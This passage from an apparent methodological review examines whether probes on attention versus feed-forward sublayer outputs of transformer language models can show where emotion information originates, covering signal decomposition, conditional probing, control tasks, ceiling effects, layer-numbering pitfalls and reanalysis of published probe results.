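Differences between sublayers would not be unique to emotion either. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, using eight vectors from each layer. The best place to read a label depended on the combination of layer and component, and a component's performance could vary substantially with depth.

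For language models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend using the normalised input to the feed-forward sublayer at 60% of the depth, which is within Keeman's range for attention. This vector is h_prev + a after rescaling, so it contains more than the attention output. On average, it recovered 86% of the accuracy gained by searching every layer and component instead of using the final residual stream.

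## What can a probe on one sublayer's output show about the source of a signal?

A probe on a sublayer's output measures how well a classifier can distinguish emotions using only that output vector. It does not measure how much of the signal in the residual stream came from that sublayer, or whether the stream already held the same information. Researchers can calculate both from the same recorded vectors, and the results can differ sharply from the probe scores.

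### Each sublayer's share of the signal

The stream's score along a fixed direction splits exactly into parts from each sublayer, so a researcher can calculate each sublayer's share of it. Let u be a direction that separates joy from sadness. For any vector x, let D(x) be the average of u·x over joyful texts minus its average over sad ones. The starting vector cancels out, which leaves:

```
D(h_L) = [D(a_1) + ... + D(a_L)] + [D(m_1) + ... + D(m_L)]

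attention's share = [D(a_1) + ... + D(a_L)] / D(h_L)
```

The feed-forward share uses the other bracket. The two shares add up to 100%, but one of them can be negative. If attention contributes 4 and the feed-forward sublayers contribute −1, the total is 3 and attention's share is 133%.

Interpretability researchers use a version of this calculation called direct logit attribution, which *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. There, u is the vector the model uses to score a candidate output word, so the shares describe the model's answer rather than a probe's. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports such shares for small transformers trained on arithmetic. In modular addition, the feed-forward sublayers supplied 88% to 99% of the correct answer's score. On another addition task, attention supplied about 60% in one model design. Because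 the split varies, we can't assume a standard one for emotion.

A feed-forward output can be divided further, because it is a sum of contributions from individual neurons. Wang and colleagues rank neurons by how much each one adds along an emotion direction. But they extract a new emotion direction after every sublayer, so their sublayer scores do not give each sublayer's share of the signal. Contributions add up only along a single fixed direction u. They also construct one reference direction per emotion by averaging those from layers 21 to 25 of their 28-layer model, and this would be a suitable u.

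The result depends on the choice of u, which can be the difference between the average joyful vector and the average sad one, or the weights of a trained probe. A probe's weights also cancel out noise, so they can point in a somewhat different direction and give each sublayer a different share of the signal. The calculation also attributes the signal to whichever sublayer wrote it to the stream, even if that sublayer only copied what another had written.

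### A worked example

Suppose a stream enters a layer with a score of zero along u. Attention adds +2 for a joyful text or −2 for a sad one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The feed-forward sublayer then adds half of the score it receives. Its output is therefore half of attention's, including the noise, and the stream leaves the layer with 1.5 times what attention added.

| Vector | Joy, average | Sadness, average | Standard deviation | Share of the change | AUROC |
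|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | −2 | 1 | two thirds | 0.998 |
| m | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | one third | 0.998 |
| h | +3 | −3 | 1.5 | all | 0.998 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on the gap between the two averages relative to the noise. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

```
AUROC = Φ( gap / (√2 × standard deviation) )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a, this is Φ(4 / 1.41) = Φ(2.83) = 0.998. For m, the gap and the noise are both half as large, so the ratio does not change.

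Attention made two thirds of the change in this layer and brought in all the information, but the probes show neither. The lowest of the best scores that Keeman reports for a, m and h is also 0.998. Scores that high can occur even when the contributions are very unequal.

The probe on the feed-forward sublayer's output would still score 0.998 if the sublayer had added only a tenth of the signal it read. It would do just as well if the sublayer had subtracted half of that signal. The output would then be −1 for joy and +1 for sadness, and the probe would learn the opposite sign. In a real model, unrelated variation in m would eventually hide a very small contribution, but a high score does not rule one out.

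If neither sublayer of a later layer adds anything along u, probes on its a and m score 0.5, which is chance. The probe on h still scores 0.998, because the stream carries the earlier additions forward, and it would do so through any number of such layers. A high score on h at layer 20 is therefore no evidence that layer 20 does anything with emotion. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains probes on only every second layer, on the grounds that representations often change little from one layer to the next.

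The same problem affects probes on the stream between the two sublayers. *To Copy or Not to Copy* cites higher probe scores after attention than after the feed-forward sublayer as evidence that attention circuits carry the signal. But the stream after attention also contains everything from earlier layers. If an earlier feed-forward sublayer had supplied the signal and the current one only added noise, the score would still be higher after attention.

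### Why feed-forward curves follow the residual stream

In Tak and colleagues' probing results, the scores for m closely track those for h, while those for a are more dispersed. This may be because, in the layer equations, a feed-forward sublayer's only input is the stream at its own token. If that stream separates joy from sadness and the sublayer responds at all to the difference, its output will usually separate them too.

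Attention outputs depend less on the stream at the colon because they mix vectors from many tokens. The heads in one layer may draw mostly on "died", and those in the next on punctuation or on the examples in the prompt. The second layer's attention output may then contain little about the emotion, even though the stream at the colon already encodes it. Scores for a can therefore rise and fall from layer to layer while those for m and h stay high.

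The curves for m and h would be similar whether the feed-forward sublayers were building the emotion signal or only copying it from their input. A late feed-forward peak likewise does not show that emotion processing continues until then, because the sublayer at 97% of the network's depth still receives a stream that contains the emotion and may copy part of it into its output.

### Measuring what a vector adds

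A researcher can test what new information a sublayer adds by giving the probe the earlier information as well as the sublayer's output. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Conditional probing* for cases where simply comparing scores is misleading. For example, suppose a vector encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. A probe on this vector would do worse than a probe on the word's starting vector, which is enough to guess the usual part of speech, even though the vector contains exactly the information that the starting vector lacks.

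Their method trains one probe on the baseline B joined to the vector x, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros:

```
gain(x given B) = score([B ; x]) − score([B ; 0])
```

ELMo is an older language model that is not a transformer. In the simple comparison, its second contextual layer was 0.04 bits behind its first for part of speech. Conditioning on the starting vector halved that gap. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information absent from the starting vector lasted into deeper layers than researchers had believed. For sentiment, which is closer to emotion, conditioning did not change the results.

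The starting vector would be a useless baseline at the colon, where it is always the same. The natural baseline for a sublayer is the stream that enters it, which is h_prev for attention and h_prev + a for the feed-forward sublayer. In the worked example, the gains are

```
gain(a given h_prev)     = 0.998 − 0.5   = 0.498
gain(m given h_prev + a) = 0.998 − 0.998 = 0
```

By this measure, all the information comes from attention. But in the decomposition, attention accounts for two thirds of the change, and the separate probes show no difference between the sublayers.

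A gain for the feed-forward sublayer would mean that it had made existing information easier for the probe to use. It could not have added new facts about the text, since its output depends entirely on the stream it reads. Hewitt and colleagues still count this as a real contribution. Their underlying theory measures usable information, which is what a given type of probe can extract, and computation can increase it. For example, a feed-forward sublayer could produce a large gain for a linear probe by combining whether an event was good and whether it happened into a single number.

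However, conditional gains understate a sublayer's contribution when it repeats a signal already in the stream. Suppose the stream already scores ±2 along u with noise of 1, and attention in the next layer adds another ±2 with its own independent noise of 1. Attention has supplied half of the total difference, but the AUROC rises by only about 0.002, from 0.998 to 0.99997, because it was already close to its maximum of 1.

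### Gains from layer to layer

*Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) applies the idea to successive layers. The simplest measure of a layer's gain is its probe accuracy minus the previous layer's. The paper also computes a conditional version, with the previous layer as the baseline, and expresses each layer's gain as a share of the sum of all positive gains.

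The tests covered seven versions of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, each trained on a different language. When the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 on average, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1. The first three layers provided 67% of the total gain. A researcher looking only at the peak would place this information in the middle of the network, although most of it had become readable much earlier.

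The same may be true of emotion. In Maheswaran and Desarkar's results for Llama 3.2 1B, about 70% of the rise in accuracy above chance had occurred by layer 4 of 16. Accuracy rises fastest near the beginning and levels off in the middle layers.

Layer gains also have weaknesses. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that the patterns varied considerably between their seven models. They point out that information can skip layers through the residual stream, and that their shares do not count losses. A gain measured on h does not separate the two sublayers, but adding a reading at h_prev + a would split each layer's gain into an attention step and a feed-forward step. Wang and colleagues record the stream at both points.

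Researchers still use these measures. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) plots the change in probe accuracy at each layer to compare how seven models retrieve an item from a 16,000-token text. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) selects a layer by estimating which one has the most usable information from the context.

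*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains probes on each layer's update, h − h_prev. According to the paper, this removes much of the information already in the stream. Subtraction removes the old vector, but a layer can write the old information again. If a later feed-forward sublayer in the worked example added a tenth of its input to the stream, the update would contain only repeated information, and a probe on it would still score 0.998.

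Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, extends conditional probing by comparing each score with both a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict:

```
recovered share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

Garg tested this on a small transformer that combines the results of simulated studies. On unfamiliar data, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the recovered share rose slightly. The drop in the probe score alone could have suggested that the representation had deteriorated. Garg also revisited four well-known probing studies of language models, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. For texts with explicit emotion words, a suitable floor would be the score of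 a classifier that only counts words.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because of its own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to what the model represents. Any success on this control task must come from the probe. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

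A control task needs items that appear in both the training and test data. Words do, so a probe can memorise an arbitrary label for "dog" and apply it to the next "dog". In emotion studies, the labels apply to whole texts, and each text appears only once. If those labels were random, no probe could predict them for new texts, so any probe would score at chance on the control task and we would learn nothing about the probe.

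*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will recover the answer. Patching recovers the answer more often with states from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the researchers assign the same random label to all states at the same position in one test, and shuffle the real labels among states at the same position in another. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher than that of the second control in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B.

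For Keeman's vignettes, the recurring feature could be the topic. A researcher could assign a random label to each of the 24 combinations of emotion and topic, so that the four texts in each combination share a label. If a probe learned these labels as well as the real emotion labels, it might be recognising bereavement and ruined careers separately, without any common representation of grief.

But even a well-designed control would not identify the source of the signal. In the worked example, probes on a, m and h would be equally selective, because each detects a real difference between joyful and sad texts.

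### Signals that the model does not use

A selective probe may still detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's final residual stream to predict the correct answers to questions the model had answered incorrectly. The probe was right 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* more directly separates the features that contribute to a probe's score from those that contribute to the predicted token. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, deleting features that contributed only to the score cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any of the predicted tokens. Deleting features that contributed only to the token changed the token every time and left the average score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the features that contributed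 to the probe's score changed a quarter of the tokens.

The layer where information is easiest to read may also differ from the layer the model relies on. In the number-base networks of *Represented Is Not Computed*, intermediate quantities were most readable at a key input position in later layers. When the researchers blocked the output positions from attending to that position in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75%. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. The output therefore depended mainly on information that attention had copied in early layers, before the quantities were most readable. An emotion probe's accuracy could likewise peak in a later layer than the one the model relies on.

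### Where normalisation takes place

The decomposition is exact only if a and m are the vectors that the model actually adds to the stream. In some models, the output of the attention or feed-forward sublayer is not yet that vector, because normalisation rescales it first. The attention step takes a different form in three of the model families in the emotion studies:

```
Llama:    h_prev + Attention(norm(h_prev))
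Gemma 2:  h_prev + norm(Attention(norm(h_prev)))
OLMo 2:   h_prev + norm(Attention(h_prev))
```

The feed-forward step follows the same pattern in each family. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes the two normalisations in Gemma 2's attention step. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in OLMo 2, but the OLMo 2 developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the form shown here, which normalises only the output. Four of Tak and colleagues' ten models and two of Keeman's six are from the Gemma 2 or OLMo 2 families.

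In these models, a researcher can record the attention output before or after the final normalisation, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the raw output for one text has a score of 2 along u and a total size of 10, while the output for another has a score of 1 and a size of 2. If normalisation rescales both to size 1, their scores become 0.2 and 0.5. The text with the stronger raw signal now contributes less to the stream. (Real normalisation also multiplies each number in the vector by a learned factor.)

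A linear probe can compensate for the learned factors in normalisation, because they are the same for every text, but not for the division by the vector's size. Tak and colleagues' equations leave out normalisation, so they do not show whether a and m are the outputs before or after it in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

### Parallel sublayers

Some models, including GPT-J and Pythia, run the two sublayers of a layer side by side. Both read the incoming stream, and the model adds their outputs together:

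```
h = h_prev + Attention(h_prev) + FeedForward(h_prev)
```

In a parallel layer, neither sublayer runs before the other, so the feed-forward sublayer cannot use attention's output from the same layer. In a parallel version of the worked example, the feed-forward sublayer would read a score of zero and add nothing. The feed-forward sublayer in the next layer would read ±2 and add ±1. The final shares would be the same as before, but the feed-forward signal would first appear one layer later.

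Neither Tak and colleagues nor Keeman studied parallel models, but these could provide a useful comparison. If attention also peaked many layers earlier in them, the order of the sublayers within a layer could not explain the earlier peak.

### Growth of the residual stream

In models that normalise only the input of each sublayer, the stream's vectors also typically grow with depth as updates accumulate (*GeoNorm*, 2026). Kim and colleagues found that the stream's variance grows roughly exponentially with depth in trained models of this type, but roughly linearly in models that also normalise the output.

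Later sublayers read a rescaled stream, so the effect of a contribution depends on its size relative to the whole stream. A score of 3 along u is 30% of a stream of size 10 but only 7.5% of one of size 40. Adding up raw contributions from all layers can therefore exaggerate the importance of the late layers.

AUROC does not change if every score in a layer doubles, but scale can still affect how a probe is trained. Many linear probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. When the vectors are small, the probe needs larger weights to separate the same texts, which increases the penalty. Unless the researcher rescales the vectors first, the probe may do somewhat worse in early layers simply because the vectors there are smaller.

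Growth in the size of the residual stream can affect measures based on raw scores more. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* assigns each concept to the layer where its average probe score rises most in a single step, which is layer 22 of 26 for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B and layer 14 for truthfulness. These scores are projections of the unscaled stream, so a late jump could partly reflect that growth. Dividing each projection by the size of the stream at that layer would show how much of the jump remains.

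## Does attention's signal peak before the feed-forward signal?

Keeman's suggestion is based on attention probes peaking earlier than feed-forward probes. Attention probes reached their highest AUROC between 43% and 75% of the way through the network, and feed-forward probes between 43% and 97%. But these peak scores were all at least 0.998 on only 80 texts, so the order depends on very few errors. Maheswaran and Desarkar published probe scores for both sublayers on a larger and harder test, where attention reaches a fairly good score sooner than feed-forward in some models but usually reaches its best score later.

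### How much one error counts

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish good performance from better. Keeman's keyword-rich texts have this problem because their emotion words make them easy to classify.

The smallest possible difference between two scores follows from the design. Each of Keeman's five test rounds, called folds, used 16 texts, two for each emotion. Suppose that Keeman calculated an AUROC for each emotion against the rest in each fold, and averaged the results:

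```
pairs per emotion and fold    = 2 × 14 = 28
pairs in total                = 28 × 8 emotions × 5 folds = 1,120
effect of one misordered pair = 1 / 1,120 = 0.0009
```

A probe that orders every pair correctly scores 1.000. One misordered pair lowers the rounded score to 0.999, and two lower it to 0.998. Keeman reports the best score for three vectors in each of six models. By this calculation, none of the 18 scores reflects more than two misordered pairs.

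Keeman does not describe the averaging, so the calculation assumes that each score is an average over folds. The confidence interval for the base Llama 8B on the vignettes supports this assumption. It runs from 0.972 to 1.003, although no AUROC can exceed 1, and such intervals are typical when a margin is added to both sides of an average over folds. If Keeman instead pooled the scores from all folds, there would be 5,600 pairs, and a score of 0.999 would mean only three to eight misordered pairs. One badly ranked text could account for all of them.

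Keeman chose AUROC over accuracy because AUROC is continuous and avoids the artificial jumps that all-or-nothing measures can create. But with only 80 texts, AUROC also moves in steps, and only two or three steps remain near the ceiling.

### Peak layers, ties and onset layers

A peak layer is the layer with the highest score, however small its lead. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, Keeman's probe on the residual stream peaks in the last of 32 layers, with an AUROC of 1.000. In the base version, it peaks at layer 18, also with an AUROC of 1.000. This 14-layer gap does not necessarily reflect a real difference between the two models.

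Suppose one text about rage scores slightly higher for grief than one text about grief does in every layer from 14 to 31, and the order reverses in layer 32. The probe then misorders one pair in each layer from 14 to 31 and none in layer 32, so its peak is layer 32, even though it was practically as good at layer 14. A single text like this could also produce the feed-forward peak at 97% of the depth.

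If several layers tie for the highest score, the peak layer also depends on whether the researcher picks the first, the last or the middle one. Ties are likely here because so many scores are at or near 1.000. Most software returns the first tied layer, but Keeman does not state a rule.

The onset layer, the first layer at which a probe comes within a stated margin of its best score, is usually a better measure. With a margin of 0.01, or 11 pairs in Keeman's test, the onset in the example above would be layer 14 or earlier, and the hard-to-classify text would not affect it. However, one unusually high score late in the network raises the threshold for every earlier layer.

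Comparisons of timing also need to use the same measure for both signals. An onset can't come after the peak of the same curve, so comparing the onset of one signal with the peak of another makes the first look earlier. Keeman does this when arguing that models detect emotion before they categorise it. For detection, Keeman reports the layer where the score levels off, and for categorisation, the layer where it peaks. Some of the gap between the two layers therefore comes from the choice of measure. The comparison between attention and feed-forward sublayers avoids this problem because it uses peaks for both.

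### How layer numbers can mislead

Researchers number layers in different ways. A model with 32 layers has 32 attention outputs and 32 feed-forward outputs, but software often returns 33 residual-stream vectors because it includes the one that enters the first layer. If the count begins at 0, residual vector 13 comes from the thirteenth layer, while attention output 13 comes from the fourteenth. Comparing them by number alone can therefore be wrong by one layer, which is 6% of the depth of Llama 3.2 1B.

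Keeman's paper contains two signs of such confusion. For the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, it lists peaks at layers 11 and 12 of 16 and gives both a normalised depth of 0.75, but 11 divided by 16 is 0.69. Layer 11 would be at 0.75 if the count started at 0, but the other eleven depths Keeman lists for residual-stream probes all equal the layer number divided by the number of layers. Either the layer number or the depth is probably a mistake.

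The other sign is in an appendix, where Keeman describes layer 0 as the token embeddings, or starting vectors. At that layer, the probe for emotional content gives neutral texts different scores, some above 0.5. But Keeman takes all vectors at the colon, which has the same starting vector in every prompt, so the probe would have to give every text the same score. Either layer 0 in that appendix already includes some processing, or the vectors come from another position.

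If Keeman divided by the number of layers throughout, the rounded depth of 0.43 is possible only at layer 18 of 42, and 0.97 only at layer 31 of 32. The earliest peaks of both sublayers would then belong to Gemma 2 9B, either base or instruction-tuned, and the latest feed-forward peak would belong to a Llama 8B. However, if Keeman counted sublayer outputs from 0, layer 31 is the Llama model's last layer, where a late peak near the ceiling means very little.

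### A test with room for differences

Maheswaran and Desarkar presented their study in March 2026, the same month as Keeman's paper. They wanted to explain why earlier studies had located emotion at different depths, so they varied the texts and the prompts. They probed five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Texts | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
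| crowd-enVENT, six emotions | 2,640 | 660 |
| Twitter posts, with labels taken from hashtags | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Everyday dialogues | 951 | 463 |
| Scenarios written by a language model, without emotion words | 1,000 | 250 |

They also used a second version of the crowd-enVENT texts with the explicit emotion words masked. Each of the six emotions in this corpus has 110 test texts, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

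The researchers compared three main prompts. The first contains only the text, and the second adds a plain instruction asking what emotion the text expresses. The third is a few-shot prompt, which includes the same two solved examples as Tak and colleagues' prompt. As a control, the researchers also used a longer version of the plain instruction, matched in length to the few-shot prompt.

The probe is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. The researchers trained separate probes for the residual stream, the attention sublayer and the feed-forward sublayer at each layer, using the vector at the last token. They mainly analyze the residual stream. They report the accuracies for the two sublayers in an appendix "for completeness" and do not compare them.

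The layer numbers start at 0, and the rest of this comparison uses the same numbering, so layer 13 is the fourteenth layer. Layer 0 is the output of the first layer, not the starting vector, from which a probe could only guess. With the few-shot prompt, the residual-stream probe at layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B is right 29% of the time, well above the 17% expected from guessing. All three sets of scores have one column per layer, so their layer numbers match.

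The crowd-enVENT texts are the most useful for comparing sublayers, because even the best probes label only about 80% of them correctly. On some of the other texts, accuracy is so close to 100% that sublayers have little room to differ. With the few-shot prompt, probes on the scenarios written by a language model reach 93% to 98%. On the dialogues, the residual-stream probe in Gemma 2 9B is 98% accurate at layer 1 and 100% accurate from layer 2 on, while in Gemma 2 2B it never exceeds 74%. Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute such differences to model size. A perfect score on human dialogues is surprising, though, and might also be due to similar texts in the training and test sets.

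### Is attention earlier?

Llama 3.1 8B with the few-shot prompt shows how much depends on the measure. Each probe's best score first appears at these layers:

| Vector | Best accuracy | First layer with that score | Onset, within 0.02 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.83 | 17 | 12 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.83 | 13 | 13 |
| Residual stream | 0.82 | 13 | 12 |

Attention peaks at layer 17, four layers after the feed-forward sublayer, which is the reverse of Keeman's order. But its onset comes one layer before the feed-forward onset. Even on this harder test, five layers tie for the best attention score and six tie for the best feed-forward score. Taking the last tied layer instead of the first would move the attention peak from 17 to 31 and the feed-forward peak from 13 to 21.

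Sampling error explains why the peaks are so unstable. For a probe that is right 80% of the time on 660 texts, the standard error is

```
√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 660 ) = 0.016
```

This is how much the accuracy would typically vary with a different sample of 660 texts. At layer 13 the attention probe scores 0.81 and the feed-forward probe 0.83, a difference of about 13 texts. If the attention probe had labelled 13 more texts correctly, both peaks would be at layer 13.

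The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two probes depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. If this happens for 10% of the texts, the standard error is about 0.012. That is smaller than it would be for two separate samples, but larger than the gap between neighbouring layers late in the network. A margin of 0.02 is therefore not too wide, and onsets that differ by a layer or two are also uncertain.

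The next table covers the other four models on the unmasked crowd-enVENT texts. Each cell gives the layer for attention, then the layer for the feed-forward sublayer. "Best" is the first layer with the highest score, "onset" is the first layer within 0.02 of that score, and "0.75" is the first layer with an accuracy of at least 0.75.

| Model (number of layers) | Few-shot: best | Few-shot: onset | Few-shot: 0.75 | Plain: best | Plain: onset | Plain: 0.75 |
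|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | 8 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 13 / 14 | 9 / 11 | 9 / 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 23 / 22 | 20 / 13 | 7 / 9 | 15 / 26 | 14 / 15 | 11 / 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 17 / 13 | 12 / 13 | 8 / 8 | 29 / 26 | 13 / 15 | 12 / 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B (26) | 21 / 19 | 13 / 16 | 8 / 13 | 24 / 18 | 14 / 18 | 12 / 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42) | 33 / 28 | 23 / 21 | 9 / 9 | 33 / 28 | 23 / 26 | 10 / 21 |

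With Keeman's few-shot prompt, attention reaches its best score later than the feed-forward sublayer in four of the five models. With the plain instruction, it does so in three. Masking the emotion words does not restore Keeman's order. When they are masked, attention still peaks later with the few-shot prompt in every model except Llama 3.2 1B.

With the few-shot prompt, the attention onset comes before the feed-forward onset in two models, after it in two and at the same layer in one. The largest difference, seven layers in Llama 3.2 3B, comes from a single high score. The model's attention probe reaches 0.83 at layer 23, while the neighbouring layers score 0.81 or below. Because the onset threshold is 0.02 below the peak, this score sets it at 0.81. With a margin of 0.03, the attention onset would move from layer 20 to layer 14, while the feed-forward onset would stay at layer 13.

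Keeman's idea has more support with the plain instruction, where attention has the earlier onset in all five models, by one to four layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the attention probe's accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.81 between layers 11 and 13, while the feed-forward probe's accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.77. The feed-forward sublayer and the residual stream don't reach 0.81 until layer 15. This is what one would expect if attention brought information about the emotion to the last token over a few layers and the rest of the network took slightly longer to reflect it.

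If both orders were equally likely, attention would come first in all five models about 3% of the time. But the models are related and were tested on the same texts, so they are not independent trials. Attention's lead also depends on the prompt. Without any instruction, its onset is later than the feed-forward onset in the three Llama models, the same in Gemma 2 2B and earlier in Gemma 2 9B.

The fixed threshold of 0.75 is the measure that most favours attention. Attention reaches it at the same layer as the feed-forward sublayer or earlier in every model, with both prompts. Its lead is at most two layers in the Llama models. In Gemma 2 9B, the lead is 11 layers with the plain instruction but disappears with the few-shot prompt. A fixed threshold also mixes how early the signal appears with how readable it is overall, because a vector that is harder to read throughout the network will reach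 any given accuracy later.

The evidence shows at most that emotion sometimes becomes readable in attention outputs a few layers before it does in feed-forward outputs, depending on the prompt and the model. Keeman's inference relied on the claim that attention peaks first, which does not hold in these results.

### Is attention easier to read?

The most striking difference in favour of attention is in Gemma 2 9B. With the plain instruction, the accuracies at layer 16 are 0.77 for the attention output, 0.59 for the feed-forward output and 0.76 for the residual stream. The attention probe therefore classifies about 119 more of the 660 texts correctly than the feed-forward probe. The standard error of this difference would be only about 0.025 even if the two probes had been tested on separate samples, and the difference is about seven times that, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

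In this model, feed-forward accuracy also falls from 0.72 at layer 10 to 0.59 at layer 16, while residual stream accuracy rises from 0.72 to 0.76. The emotion is almost certainly readable in the feed-forward sublayer's input at layer 16, but the sublayer's output preserves much less of it. Feed-forward accuracy therefore does not always follow residual stream accuracy, although it does so closely in the Llama models.

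The smaller Gemma model shows the same pattern. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the plain instruction gives 0.77 for attention and 0.60 for the feed-forward sublayer. But among these prompts, the gap is large only with the short plain instruction. With the few-shot prompt, it shrinks to 0.80 against 0.74 in the 9B model and 0.76 against 0.73 in the 2B model. It is also small without an instruction, and with a longer version of the plain instruction, which gives 0.69 and 0.65 for Gemma 2 9B at layer 16.

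Single layers can be unrepresentative, so the following figures are averaged over all layers of a model. They are attention accuracy minus feed-forward accuracy, in percentage points, on the same crowd-enVENT texts.

| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
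| Gemma 2 2B | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

When the prompt asks for the emotion, attention has no overall advantage in the Llama models. In the Gemma models it has a modest advantage, nearly all of it in roughly the first half of the network, after which the feed-forward probes catch up. With the few-shot prompt, the best scores of the two sublayers differ by at most 0.01 in all five models.

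Without an instruction, the attention signal is easier to read than the feed-forward signal in all five models. This result is hard to apply to Keeman's claim, which concerns a prompt that asks for an emotion, but it shows that the Llama models also have this difference, at least in this setting.

Attention also does better overall on the Twitter posts. With the few-shot prompt, the best attention and feed-forward scores are level at 0.78 in Llama 3.2 1B, but attention leads 0.81 to 0.77 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.78 to 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.80 to 0.72 in both Gemma models. The test set has 2,000 posts, so each score has a standard error of about 0.009, and the Gemma differences are far too large to be sampling error. In the Gemma models, the attention probes also outperform the residual-stream probes, which score 0.77 and 0.75 at best.

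A linear probe can detect emotion more easily in an attention output than in the residual stream it joins, because unrelated information from earlier layers can obscure the emotion in the stream. Better probe results on the attention output therefore do not show that attention supplied more of the signal.

The method may also have contributed to the Gemma gaps. Maheswaran and Desarkar list the same penalty on large weights for every probe and mention no rescaling of the vectors, so probes may do worse in Gemma layers with small feed-forward outputs. Where they recorded the outputs could matter too, since Gemma 2 normalises them before adding them to the stream. Standardising all vectors before training the probes would show how much of the gap remains.

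The evidence that attention's signal is easier to read is therefore stronger than the evidence that it peaks earlier, but mainly for Gemma models and for certain texts and prompts. In the Llama models, attention and feed-forward outputs are about equally readable on the corpus and with the kind of prompt that Keeman and Tak et al. used.

### What a sound test would report

A useful comparison would start with a task where the best probes score clearly below the ceiling, such as the unfiltered crowd-enVENT texts. Keeman's vignettes are also harder than the keyword-rich texts, with best AUROCs of 0.933 to 0.989 on the residual stream. Keeman also recorded all three vectors for the vignettes, but gives no peak depths for the attention and feed-forward probes.

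Twelve vignettes for each emotion would still be too few to settle small differences. The confidence interval for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, for example, runs from 0.904 to 0.963. Keeman designed the larger *AIPsy-Affect* collection for finer comparisons that the original set could not resolve, such as the effect of an emotion's intensity. It could also be used to compare sublayers, although Keeman does not list this among its intended uses.

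The researcher would then put an interval around the difference in onset, using a method called the bootstrap. From the 660 test texts, a program draws 660 at random, allowing repeats, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all. It recalculates both accuracy curves on this sample and records

```
d = onset of attention − onset of feed-forward
```

After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of d form the interval. An interval from −4 to −1 would mean that attention's signal reliably peaks one to four layers before the feed-forward signal, while an interval from −5 to +6 would be too wide to establish an order. Both probes must use the same texts in each repetition, because a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

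This procedure measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Retraining the probes on different samples would show how much the result depends on the training texts. Cross-validation would use each of the 3,300 texts for the six emotions as a test text once. If the two probes disagreed on about 10% of the texts, this would reduce the standard error of their difference in accuracy from 0.012 to about 0.006.

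A study should report the onset for at least two margins and for one fixed threshold shared by both sublayers. If attention had the earlier onset in every case, neither a single high score nor a general difference in readability could easily explain the result. The study could also report the peak layer and any layers tied with it.

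## Does the result follow from reading only the last token?

The evidence on depth comes mainly from the last token of the prompt. In the prompt that Tak and colleagues designed and Keeman reused, this token is the colon after "Answer". A colon has no emotional meaning, so anything the model represents there about the writer's feelings must have come from other tokens through attention. Attention would therefore look important at this position in any transformer, for almost any property of a text.

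### Why attention has to matter at the colon

The argument follows from the layer equations. At the colon,

```
h_0 = the same vector for every text
h_1 = h_0 + a_1 + FeedForward(h_0 + a_1)
```

If a_1 were also the same for every text, h_1 would be too, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. So a sad text and a joyful one can differ at the colon only once some attention output there differs. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues make the same point about factual questions.

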